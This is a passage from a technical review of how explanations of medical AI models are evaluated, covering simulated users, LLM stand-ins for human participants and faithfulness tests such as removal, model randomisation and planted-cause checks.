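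One of their tasks was to judge whether raising a feature would raise a model's prediction. Crowd workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and had to say whether the predicted price would go up if the piece were longer. Each piece had its own pricing model. In some models, the price rose with length up to a certain point and then fell, and in others it fell and then rose, so a fixed rule such as "longer costs more" would not work for every piece.

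SHAP is poorly suited to this question. Suppose length contributes −(length − 12.5)² to the price, so the price peaks at a length of 12.5, and the lengths in the model's training data are spread evenly from 7.5 to 17.5. The average contribution is then about −8.33. Pieces of length 11.5 and 13.5 are both one unit from the peak, so length contributes −1 to each price. SHAP subtracts the average and gives both pieces the same value, −1 − (−8.33) = +7.33, even though lengthening the shorter piece a little would raise its price and lengthening the longer one would lower it. LIME fits a straight line around each piece, with a slope of about +2 for the shorter piece and −2 for the longer one, so the sign of the slope answers the question.

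The table shows how often the agent and the crowd workers were right. Twenty workers saw each display and answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions. A GAM adds up one curve per feature, so its explanation comes straight from the model.

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
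| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

Both the agent and the workers did best with LIME by a wide margin, and the workers' advantage with LIME over every other display was statistically significant. The workers did no better than guessing with the other three displays, and their results with those three did not differ significantly. The agent's ranking of the three was the reverse of the workers' with 1,000 training examples and the same as theirs with 16, but the differences are too small for either result to mean much.

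### Why the order can agree when the scores don't

The agent scored 30 points higher than the workers with LIME. It had far more practice and could pick up any regular pattern in the numbers. Some workers discovered how to use LIME's numbers and others never did, so their scores varied, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

A simulation can be this far out and still put explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare it to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the amount by which the simulation's average differs from it. For two explanations i and j, the simulation is certain to keep the order if

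|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

In words, the difference between the simulation's two errors must be smaller than the gap between people's two scores.

In the furniture task, people's scores with LIME and SHAP differed by 28.0 points. The agent with 1,000 examples overestimated these scores by 30.3 points with LIME and 23.5 with SHAP. Because the two errors differed by only 6.8 points, the agent still ranked LIME and SHAP in the correct order. People scored 7.2 points higher with no explanation than with SHAP. The agent's overestimate was 11.7 points with no explanation, 11.8 less than with SHAP, so it ranked these two conditions in the wrong order.

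The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the errors differ by more than the human gap but in the same direction, the simulation exaggerates the gap but still gives the right order. More seriously, nobody can check the condition in advance, because calculating the errors requires the human scores that the simulation was meant to replace.

### Information is necessary but not sufficient

Screening explanations with an agent is based on the idea that participants can't get an answer from an explanation that contains no information about it. If a model trained on 1,000 examples gets nothing useful from a display, a person with 15 practice questions probably won't either.

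An agent's success with an explanation doesn't show that people will succeed with it, because they may fail to use information that is there. In pilot studies, Chen and colleagues found that participants struggled when a piece of furniture had three or more features, so the researchers limited the task to two. They also found that a fuller description of the importance scores led many participants to assume that a positive score for length meant a longer piece would cost more. An agent doesn't read the instructions or see a cluttered screen, and a more complicated explanation may even raise its score. An agent can also score well with an explanation that is unfaithful to the model, so Chen and colleagues advise researchers to check faithfulness separately.

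An agent can also score well because an explanation reveals the answer. In another task, participants predicted a model's output, and the LIME display included the output of LIME's simplified formula. The agent was right 100% of the time with that display and 96.3% of the time with only the formula's weights.

Even the claim that information is necessary needs qualifying for medical decisions. In all three tasks that Chen and colleagues simulated, the agent had to answer a question about a model (what it would predict, how its prediction would change, or whether its training data contained a fault), whereas a doctor has to answer a question about a patient. Like the ideal decision-maker that Guo and colleagues describe, an agent that already has the patient's measurements and the risk score may gain almost nothing from an attribution. The experienced doctors in the invented hospital gained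 from the attribution because they knew about the patient's seizure, which was not in the data. An agent without that knowledge would wrongly reject a helpful explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method would fail in fields where people still learn better than machines do.

The method is more convincing as a way to design a study. When finding faulty training data, the agent with SHAP was right 63.2% of the time when it saw one case from each model, 84.0% with ten and 99.8% with 100. The researchers therefore gave human participants plots combining the explanations of 1,000 cases. Like the agent, the participants did best with SHAP and GAM.

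### Language models as participants

A language model needs no training on the task and already has some general knowledge, including medical knowledge. It can also rate an explanation or output a confidence level, which the agent in SimEvals cannot do.

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues gave seven language models the questions from an experiment by Celar and Byrne. The original participants saw an app's predictions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Each prediction came with either a counterfactual explanation or a causal one, which gave the reason for the outcome. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's answer in new cases and said how confident they felt.

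The original analysis tested the effects of the explanation, of familiarity and of their interaction on each of these three measures, which makes nine results. The two best language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of these. All seven models did best at predicting the app's answer and worst on confidence. The smaller of two Llama models agreed with people more often than the larger.

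A model could match six of the nine results by chance. If every match were a coin toss, a model would get six or more about 25% of the time, and at least one of seven models would do so about 87% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the nine results are related and a match had to include the direction of an effect. The consistent success on predictions also suggests more than luck. But a researcher without human results for comparison would not know which of the seven models to trust.

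The main attraction of simulated users is that they allow experiments on a large scale. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used language models to compare explanations that described the broader concepts behind text classifiers' decisions. The language model read a description of the task, studied examples of the classifier's decisions, and then predicted its decisions on new texts. The researchers withheld the explanations during this final stage because they could have revealed the answers. They ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o mini for about $7. Two other language models ranked the explanation methods similarly.

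Explanations made no measurable difference when the categories had their real names, such as "surgeon", because the language model could sort the texts without them. They helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". A language model with extensive medical knowledge might likewise not use explanations of a diagnosis, and researchers can't hide the names of diseases without changing the task.

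Poché and colleagues admit that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods similarly. The agreement between three language models isn't proof, because models trained on much the same text may make the same errors.

Language models can also learn to predict people's opinions. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, collected ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations from 206 people, on qualities such as feasibility, fairness and trust. After further training on some of these ratings, the best model assigned other ratings to the correct one of three bands up to 85% of the time, compared with at most 63% before that training. Using such a model could save the cost of another survey, but it would still measure approval rather than performance.

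### Fourteen models and five human studies

The team that ran the broadest test so far was led by Kenny, also the lead author of the self-driving car study. They adapted five published studies for 14 language models and compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed order.

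| What participants did | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learned a rule from explained examples and applied it to new cases | 0.71 |
| Judged whether someone earned over $50,000, with or without a model's advice | 0.67 |
| Improved a diabetes model by editing its training data | 0.57 |
| Rated their willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | 0.51 |
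| **All five** | **0.65** |

The overall figure has a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.67. The 14 individual language models all scored above zero, from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, the same as GPT-5 and below the cheaper GPT-5 mini.

An average correlation of 0.65 is evidence that language models pick up something about how people respond, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because three of the five studies compared only three displays. With three displays and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order gives a positive value half the time. A value of 0.5 means that the simulation swapped two neighbouring displays, and if these are the top two, it ranked the wrong display first.

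The loan figure, by contrast, shows that language models were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, as were the original participants. It does not compare the two sets of ratings plan by plan.

Kenny and colleagues also report two less suitable comparisons that they left out of the main results. One was a second version of the advice study, in which participants guessed people's professions from short biographies. The language models did so well on their own that explanations could hardly improve their results. The other used a cruder measure of how much a loan plan would change, and the researchers decided to exclude it only after the fact.

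The advice study matters most for medicine, but its language models saw either no advice or advice with one of two kinds of explanation, never advice alone. The result therefore can't show whether a language model would estimate U correctly.

### The study with healthcare professionals

Only one of the five original studies recruited people who work in healthcare. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested 70 nurses, healthcare assistants, paramedics and trainees, 63 of them under 30. They had 15 minutes to improve a diabetes prediction model by removing features or unusual patients from its training data. One group saw a dashboard describing the data and its faults. Another saw which features the model relied on and the main rules it seemed to follow. A third saw both.

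The combined dashboard led to significantly more accurate models than either of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.10). Kenny and colleagues needed a complete ranking, so they placed the data dashboard second.

That ranking may be less reliable than the p-value suggests. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25% of the 25 people with the data dashboard improved the model, compared with 40% of the 27 people with the model dashboard. But 59.25% is 16 people out of 27, and 40% is 10 out of 25, so either the percentages or the group sizes must have been swapped.

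Each language model played a medical professional and had five attempts to improve the diabetes model. Kenny and colleagues repeated this 100 times per dashboard for all but one language model, which had 40 repeats. Six of the 14 language models reproduced the human order of the dashboards exactly, six swapped one neighbouring pair, and two had a correlation of −0.5 with the human order. The average correlation was 0.57, but only five language models had a correlation whose margin of error was entirely above zero.

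Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus were the two with negative correlations. Both had reproduced the human order perfectly in the teaching and advice studies and were among the strongest on the loan task. Their success on these three studies with lay people did not carry over to the one with healthcare workers, so a team that had chosen its simulated user from those results would have been misled.

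Part of the problem was that the researchers measured success coarsely. They tested each edited diabetes model on 116 patients, so one extra correct prediction raised its accuracy by almost one percentage point. In a sample of 420 responses, 40 set a new best score, and 19 of those beat the previous best by one correct prediction. About a fifth of the 420 responses also contradicted the numbers or rules that the language model had been given.

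Even a perfect match would provide little evidence about local explanations in clinical care. The dashboards described the whole model, participants made no decisions about patients, and no group worked without explanations. The participants were also not doctors, although Kenny and colleagues call them physicians when describing the comparison.

### What a simulated clinician would have to reproduce

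The largest obstacle is that explanations usually make little difference to clinicians. When neurosurgeons graded brain tumours, the difference between advice alone and advice with a saliency map was 0.8 percentage points. A simulation is certain to rank the two displays correctly only if its errors on them differ by less than 0.8 points. In the furniture task, the agent's errors differed by 6.8 and 11.8 points.

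Kenny and colleagues examined 26 pairs of displays from four of the studies. As one would expect, the more people's scores differed between the two displays, the more of the 14 language models ranked them in the right order (a correlation of 0.54). The pairs overlap, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that simulation works best when the answer is fairly obvious.

Collecting more responses from a language model gives a more precise estimate of the model's answers but doesn't reduce its error as a stand-in for people. With 100 responses per display, the models recovered on average 93.4% of the orderings they gave with all their responses, and with 300 they recovered 96.7%.

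Repeated answers also vary for the wrong reason. The variation among human answers has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages

A hundred answers from one language model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like answers from a hundred doctors. A simulation of the average clinician would miss differences like those among the clinicians who estimated fetal age. *Item-Mean Surrogates: Why Richer Personas Fail to Deliver Individual Fidelity* (2026) argues that more detailed personas do not make a model reproduce individuals faithfully, so telling it to answer as a tired resident or a senior consultant may not solve the problem.

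Over-reliance is even harder to imitate, because the simulated doctor has to make the same mistakes as a real one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a language model. The invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. A simulated physician who knew more dermatology than they did would reject more of the wrong answers and make the tool look safer than it is, while one who knew less might accept more of them and make it look less safe.

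Getting the direction of each effect right would not be enough. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* addresses this in a study of how people rate the accuracy of news headlines. The experiment (2026) found that language models can show whether an effect exists and which way it goes, but not necessarily how large it is or how much it varies between groups. For explanations, the sizes can decide the sign of U. Lay people in the dermatology experiment gained 2.9 points overall from written explanations, because a gain of 4.8 points on the model's 10 right predictions outweighed a loss of 6.5 on its 2 wrong ones. Suppose a simulation got both directions right but put the loss at 30 points. It would find

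U = (10 × 4.8 − 2 × 30) / 12 = −1.0 points

and the developer would drop an explanation that helped.

Time pressure is another difference between clinicians and simulated users. Clinicians may skip an explanation that slows them down, but a language model receives all of it as input, even if the prompt describes a busy clinic. Researchers could prompt the model to simulate a rushed clinician, but they would still need real clinicians to check whether the simulation was realistic.

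### Screening before a human study

The researchers who developed these methods mostly recommend them for the stage before a human study. Chen and colleagues intend SimEvals to inform studies with people, not replace them. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest using language models to refine a design before approaching clinicians, but say this can't measure clinicians' real trust. Kenny and colleagues don't expect their results to replace user testing either. They advise researchers to include a control without explanations and try language models from several families before testing a shortlist with people.

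Screening displays with simulated users first could considerably reduce the number of clinicians a study needs. Suppose a hospital has six possible displays for its sepsis model and wants to compare each with the advice alone. Detecting an effect as small as the one among the sonographers takes 232 clinicians per group, so seven separate groups, one for each display and one for the advice alone, would need 1,624 clinicians. If a simulation cut the six displays to two, three groups would need 696.

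The best display may be among the four the hospital discards, and no later result will reveal the mistake. A poor display that passes the screen wastes one group of clinicians, but the study will probably show that it is poor. Simulation is therefore safer for removing displays that do very badly than for picking a winner from several that score about the same. A hospital could also keep one display that its own doctors favour, regardless of its score in the simulation.

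Before relying on such a screen, researchers could check whether it reproduces the results of a finished clinician study. To match the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, for example, simulated doctors should become about 10 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it comes with a comparatively correct text. Even a match could be misleading, because the published results may have been in the language model's training data. Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the film ratings from one of their five studies. It did so poorly, but they note that this doesn't rule out an influence. A clinician study whose results are not yet public would be a fairer test.

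## What can be tested without any users?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful using only the model and some cases. These functionally-grounded tests can show that an explanation misrepresents the model, but they can't measure U, because nobody makes a decision.

### Removing the important inputs

If a model relies on an input, removing it should usually change the output. A removal test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, or replaces them with neutral values, and measures how much the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three standard measures of this kind can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

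Two of the measures apply to a short list of inputs that the explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = output for the full case − output without the listed inputs

sufficiency = output for the full case − output with only the listed inputs

A good list has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model needed those inputs to make its prediction, and a low sufficiency score, because they are enough by themselves.

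A simplified sepsis model shows how the two can conflict. Suppose it starts at a risk of 35%, adds 20 points in total if lactate, procalcitonin or both are high, and adds 10 points for fast breathing. The woman in the emergency department has all three signs, so the model predicts a risk of 65%.

| Listed inputs | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
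| Lactate and fast breathing | 55% | 10 | 65% | 0 |
| Lactate and procalcitonin | 45% | 20 | 55% | 10 |

Sufficiency favours the first list because it contains enough to produce the whole score, while comprehensiveness favours the second because it contains the two inputs whose removal would lower the score most. Neither list is wrong. The measures disagree because lactate and procalcitonin duplicate each other in this model. If each input added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other inputs, the two measures would add up to the same total for every list, so they would always agree on which list was better.

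The third measure, infidelity, tests the numbers in a feature attribution by averaging (predicted change − actual change)² over many alterations of the case. SHAP would give each of the woman's three signs 10 points. Removing lactate alone should then lower the output by 10 points, but the output stays at 65% because procalcitonin is still high. Removing both lowers it by 20 points, as predicted. Over these two removals, infidelity is (10² + 0²) / 2 = 50, where 0 would be perfect. The SHAP values are still correct by SHAP's own definition, which shares credit between inputs and is not meant to predict the effect of removing one.

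Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. A doctor who suspects a contaminated blood sample wants to know what the risk would be without those results, so comprehensiveness is the relevant measure. A low score on a different measure would be a poor reason to reject the explanation.

Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a chest X-ray with a grey square over one lung. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this problem. Researchers rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, overwrite the top share with a fixed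 value, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The overwritten pixels carried information if accuracy falls, but if it doesn't, they may have been unimportant or other pixels may carry the same information.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that accuracy did not drop much for three explanation methods until 70% of the pixels were removed, which suggests that those methods ranked pixels badly. But it also found that smoothing alone raised the score of another method's maps to the level of the best method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone.

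Retraining also causes a problem for local explanations, because the retrained model is not the one the doctor uses. If researchers deleted lactate from every record, a new sepsis model could use procalcitonin instead and lose little accuracy, even if the original had relied heavily on lactate. ROAR can show whether a method tends to find informative inputs across a dataset, but it provides little evidence about one patient's explanation.

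### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if somebody destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for image models. In the first, they replaced the weights a network had learned with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new saliency map at each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained another network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

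Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which produces coarser maps from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to the scans at random, it can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

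Looking at the maps is not enough to apply the test. Some methods multiply each input by its gradient, so large inputs tend to dominate regardless of the weights. For example, a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might receive inputs of 8 and 1. With learned weights of 0.5 and 0.4, such a method gives 4 and 0.4. With random weights of −0.3 and 0.6, it gives −2.4 and 0.6. The first input looks more important both times, although its attribution has changed sign. Similarly, the outline of a bird remained visible in the researchers' maps after they had randomised several layers, although the correlation between the signed values had fallen to about zero.

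Whether a method fails can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, the maps for trained and untrained networks may both show that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. Researchers should therefore randomise the model they intend to explain and test it on the kind of images it will be used on. A map that doesn't change under those conditions should not be shown to doctors as an explanation of the model.

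Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a program that used the weights only to choose a random patch of the image would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless applies the test to its own model and takes the large change in the maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

### Planting a known cause

Nobody knows the correct explanations for a real model's outputs, but researchers can create a case where the correct explanation is known by planting a cause in the training data. The photographs in which every wolf stood in snow are one example. Researchers might similarly add a small letter P to the corner of every training X-ray that shows pneumonia. After training, they would add the letter to healthy X-rays. If the model now classifies these as pneumonia, the letter is driving its output, and a faithful saliency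 map should highlight it.

A common score is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area where the map and the letter overlap by the total area that either covers. If the letter covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 150, of which 60 are on the letter, the IoU is 60 / (100 + 150 − 60) = 0.32. A more lenient test requires only that the brightest point of the map fall on the letter.

Adding the letter to healthy X-rays is essential. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a model's high accuracy on data with a planted feature does not guarantee that it relies on that feature. If the model relied on the lungs instead, a faithful map would not highlight the letter and would unfairly fail the test.

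Once researchers have confirmed that the model uses the planted cause, a map that misses it is unfaithful, and the method is unfit for finding causes of that kind. A method that finds the planted cause may still miss others. A letter in a corner is small and separate from the rest of the image, whereas the bias towards older patients in Jabbour's experiment showed up as a faint difference in bone density.

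### Small changes and repeated runs

A stability test makes a small change to a case and checks whether the explanation changes out of proportion. Suppose the woman's temperature rises from 38.6°C to 38.7°C and her risk stays at 62%, but lactate's contribution drops from 14 points to 3. The explanation a doctor sees for the same risk would then depend on when a nurse took the temperature. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which LIME and SHAP were unstable.

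However, the jump could be faithful to the model. If the model has a rule that applies only above 38.65°C, it did calculate the two similar risks differently. Running LIME twice on the unaltered case avoids this ambiguity. The patient and the model stay the same, but LIME draws a new random sample of altered copies each time, so any difference between the runs comes from LIME's sampling. A larger sample may solve the problem, but if it doesn't, the numbers are too noisy to use.

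Stability is easy to achieve and proves little. An explanation that named age as the main influence for every patient would be perfectly stable.

### Agreement between methods

Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers based several measures on these interviews. The simplest is

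feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If SHAP's top three features for the woman are lactate, procalcitonin and breathing, and LIME's are lactate, breathing and temperature, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement is 1/3, because it counts only features in the same position in both lists, and only lactate is.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For an image model, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the picture similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

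Some of the higher figures partly reflect chance overlap. One dataset, on the risk that defendants will reoffend, has only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as LIME and SHAP did for the price of furniture. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since similar methods can share an error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. The resulting models may be easier to explain, but agreement after such training is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues see more value in agreement between a method applied after training and an explanation built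 into the model, because the two work differently.

Practitioners have little basis for choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to data scientists, engineers and academic researchers. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Clinicians may worry about this less. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate, along with the three main factors behind each alert according to two explanation methods. For one of the two patients, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the ward's alarm, and the second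 method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much, as long as the alert was right. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and some said that different evidence often leads to the same decision. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions mattered more to them than accurate explanations. One senior doctor preferred the second method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

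This tolerance is reasonable for an alert that only sends someone to the bedside. It would be riskier for a recommended drug dose, where the reasons might determine whether a doctor accepts it. More importantly, every alert in the scenarios was correct. A nurse on a ward doesn't know whether an alert is correct when it arrives, so conflicting explanations might be a useful warning or a dangerous distraction. The interviews can't show which, because Rahman and colleagues recorded what clinicians thought and did not measure their decisions.

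### Comparison with clinical knowledge

Many medical papers check an explanation against what doctors would expect to see. For *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 GradCAM heatmaps and judged that 95 at least partly matched the expected region. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 between its heatmaps and the lesions radiologists outlined.

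These comparisons test whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model should look wrong to an expert. Suppose radiologists mark the lungs in all 100 X-rays, but a pneumonia model relies on the lungs in only 80 and on a hospital's marker in the other 20. A faithful method highlights the marker in those 20, so it agrees with the radiologists in only 80. A method that always highlights the lungs agrees in all 100, so choosing by expert agreement would favor it even though it hides the model's reliance on the marker.

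The PulmoX-Net review included only X-rays that the model had classified correctly, which makes such faults harder to find. Even so, the clinicians noticed attention to image artefacts, such as marks unrelated to the patient's lungs, in nine of the 100 heatmaps. If those heatmaps are faithful, they may be the most valuable of the set, because they suggest that the model sometimes relies on artefacts even when its classification is correct.

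Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Researchers have compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten kinds of chest X-ray finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own. All seven methods matched the reference less well than the three other radiologists did. GradCAM was generally the best method, but its average overlap with the reference was 24% worse than those radiologists', and it did especially badly on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. The model was excellent at recognising tubes and other support devices, yet the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the heatmap misrepresented the model, or the model identified patients with devices by something else in the image, and comparing heatmaps with outlines can't show which.

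The same applies to feature attributions for patient records. Rahman and colleagues appear to have judged the explanations in their scenarios by whether the top factor matched the vital sign that set off the alarm. But the model made its prediction hours earlier and may have relied on other measurements. If it did, a faithful explanation would have named those measurements and been counted as less correct.

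Comparing explanations with expert judgment becomes useful after the explanation method has passed tests of faithfulness. If a heatmap then highlights a hospital marker, that is evidence that the model relies on the marker, and the developers should investigate. They should also consider that the model may have found something real that doctors overlook.

### Do better scores mean more help for people?

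Baer and colleagues tested this directly by controlling how correct an explanation was. Their 200 online participants, all with university degrees, saw wavy curves that a simulated AI had labelled A or B. The label depended on whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley, which was hard to spot among the other bumps. A heatmap marked the stretch, and the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's label for 20 more.

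| Heatmap overlap with the true cause | Correct predictions (guessing = 50%) | Participants who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did significantly worse with heatmaps that scored 70% or 55% than with those that scored 100%. Their performance did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, so a developer who raised the score from 55% to 70% would have helped these users almost not at all. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, with a margin from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants did little better than guessing.

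These thresholds probably don't carry over to medicine. The participants knew nothing about the curves, whereas a radiologist who sees a heatmap covering 70% of a lung nodule can recognise the rest. The participants also predicted the AI's answers and made no decisions of their own. The experiment does show that a higher faithfulness score can fail to help people even when the score is exactly right, and scores for real models are rarely exact.

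Earlier experiments with real explanation methods found an even weaker connection. Baer and colleagues describe one by Colin and colleagues in which correctness scores had no clear link to how well people predicted an image model's output. On some datasets, people did worse with higher-scoring explanations. The methods also differed in how cluttered their maps looked, which may have hidden a benefit of correctness. The saliency maps that Jin and colleagues chose for their faithfulness also did little to improve the neurosurgeons' accuracy.

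*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated metrics matched people's ratings only weakly, and that combining several metrics didn't reliably help. This is a good reason not to use the metrics to predict which explanations people will like. The result doesn't show whether the metrics predict which explanations improve decisions, because ratings are a poor guide to that too.

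### Which failures are enough to reject an explanation?

Researchers are justified in rejecting an explanation as an account of the model if it stays the same when they randomise the model and test it on the kind of cases it will handle, if it misses a planted cause that the model demonstrably uses, or if it changes substantially between runs on the same case, even with a large sample. None of these checks needs a clinician, and a hospital that runs them first won't waste its doctors' time on a display that has nothing to do with the model.

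The other failures need investigation. A low removal score may come from duplicated inputs or a poorly chosen measure. If the explanation changes sharply after a small change to the input, the model's behaviour may have changed sharply too. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things. An explanation that conflicts with a doctor's expectations may have exposed a flaw in the model.

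Even when these tests justify rejecting an explanation, they show only that it is unfaithful. The rigged highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would fail the tests but still help users decide when to distrust the output. A developer who wanted to keep such a display would need a user study to justify it, because its only value would be its effect on people.

Passing all of these tests does not show that an explanation is useful, because none of them involves users. A perfectly faithful attribution may show doctors only what they already know, and the attribution that misled the new doctors in the invented hospital could have passed them all.

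## What may be claimed when no user study is run?

Researchers who have tested an explanation only on a model may claim that it is faithful or stable if it passed the relevant tests. They may not claim that it helps clinicians, because usefulness is a difference in people's performance, which they did not measure. It is harder to decide whether such a paper is worth publishing, and whether explaining single predictions to clinicians is worth the effort at all.

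### No usefulness without the intended users

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write in *Evaluating Explainability* that researchers can assess an explanation's usefulness only through studies with medical professionals. They suggest having people do the task with and without the explanation, and judging it useful if people do better or finish sooner with it.

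One reply is that people often have to judge usefulness before anyone has run the right study. A hospital choosing a display this month can only predict how useful it will be from experiments with similar tools. Standard saliency maps have added little to clinicians' accuracy in several specialties, so a developer with a new saliency map can reasonably expect the same result without running a study. That prediction may be better supported than the result of a new experiment with eight doctors.

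The forecast still depends on earlier studies with users, so the reply weakens the case for requiring a new study in every paper, but not the case for testing explanations with users. The reply also works better for pessimistic forecasts than for optimistic ones. Few studies have found a clear benefit, so a developer who predicts one has little to extrapolate from.

### Stopping at an early stage

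*Artificial Intelligence in Glioma Imaging* (Jin and colleagues, 2019), a review of AI for brain tumours, proposes four phases for evaluating medical AI. They are modelled on drug trials, where researchers don't expect a first trial to prove that a drug works. Jin and colleagues designed the phases for AI tools as a whole, and the last column of the table extends them to explanations.

| Phase | Setting | Example of an AI tool | Equivalent for an explanation |
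|---|---|---|---|
| I | Test data, no users | A program sorts glioma patients into six subtypes with 75–96% accuracy | Tests of faithfulness and stability |
| II | Clinicians doing simulated tasks | Physicians rule out knee ligament tears more accurately with a model's predictions | A vignette study of advice with and without the explanation |
| III | A randomised trial in real care | In a trial with 1,058 patients, an AI tool raises the detection rate of precancerous growths during colonoscopy from 20% to 30% | A trial in which only some clinicians see the explanation |
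| IV | Monitoring after launch | Software support and surveillance | Checks on whether clinicians still read it, and whether it still helps after updates |

On this view, a paper on a new explanation method can report only phase I if phase I supports all its claims. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that evidence should match the claim implies the same.

Lago and colleagues divide phase I into three tests, all of which use existing data. They test first for consistency (their word for stability), then for plausibility, and then for fidelity (their word for faithfulness). Only explanations that pass all three go on to clinicians, which saves the clinicians' time.

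Lago and colleagues tried the tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. They used two methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, to produce heatmaps for a model that detects lesions. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better and were more faithful to the model. No clinicians took part, and the researchers follow the rule they propose by drawing no conclusion about whether either method's heatmaps are useful.

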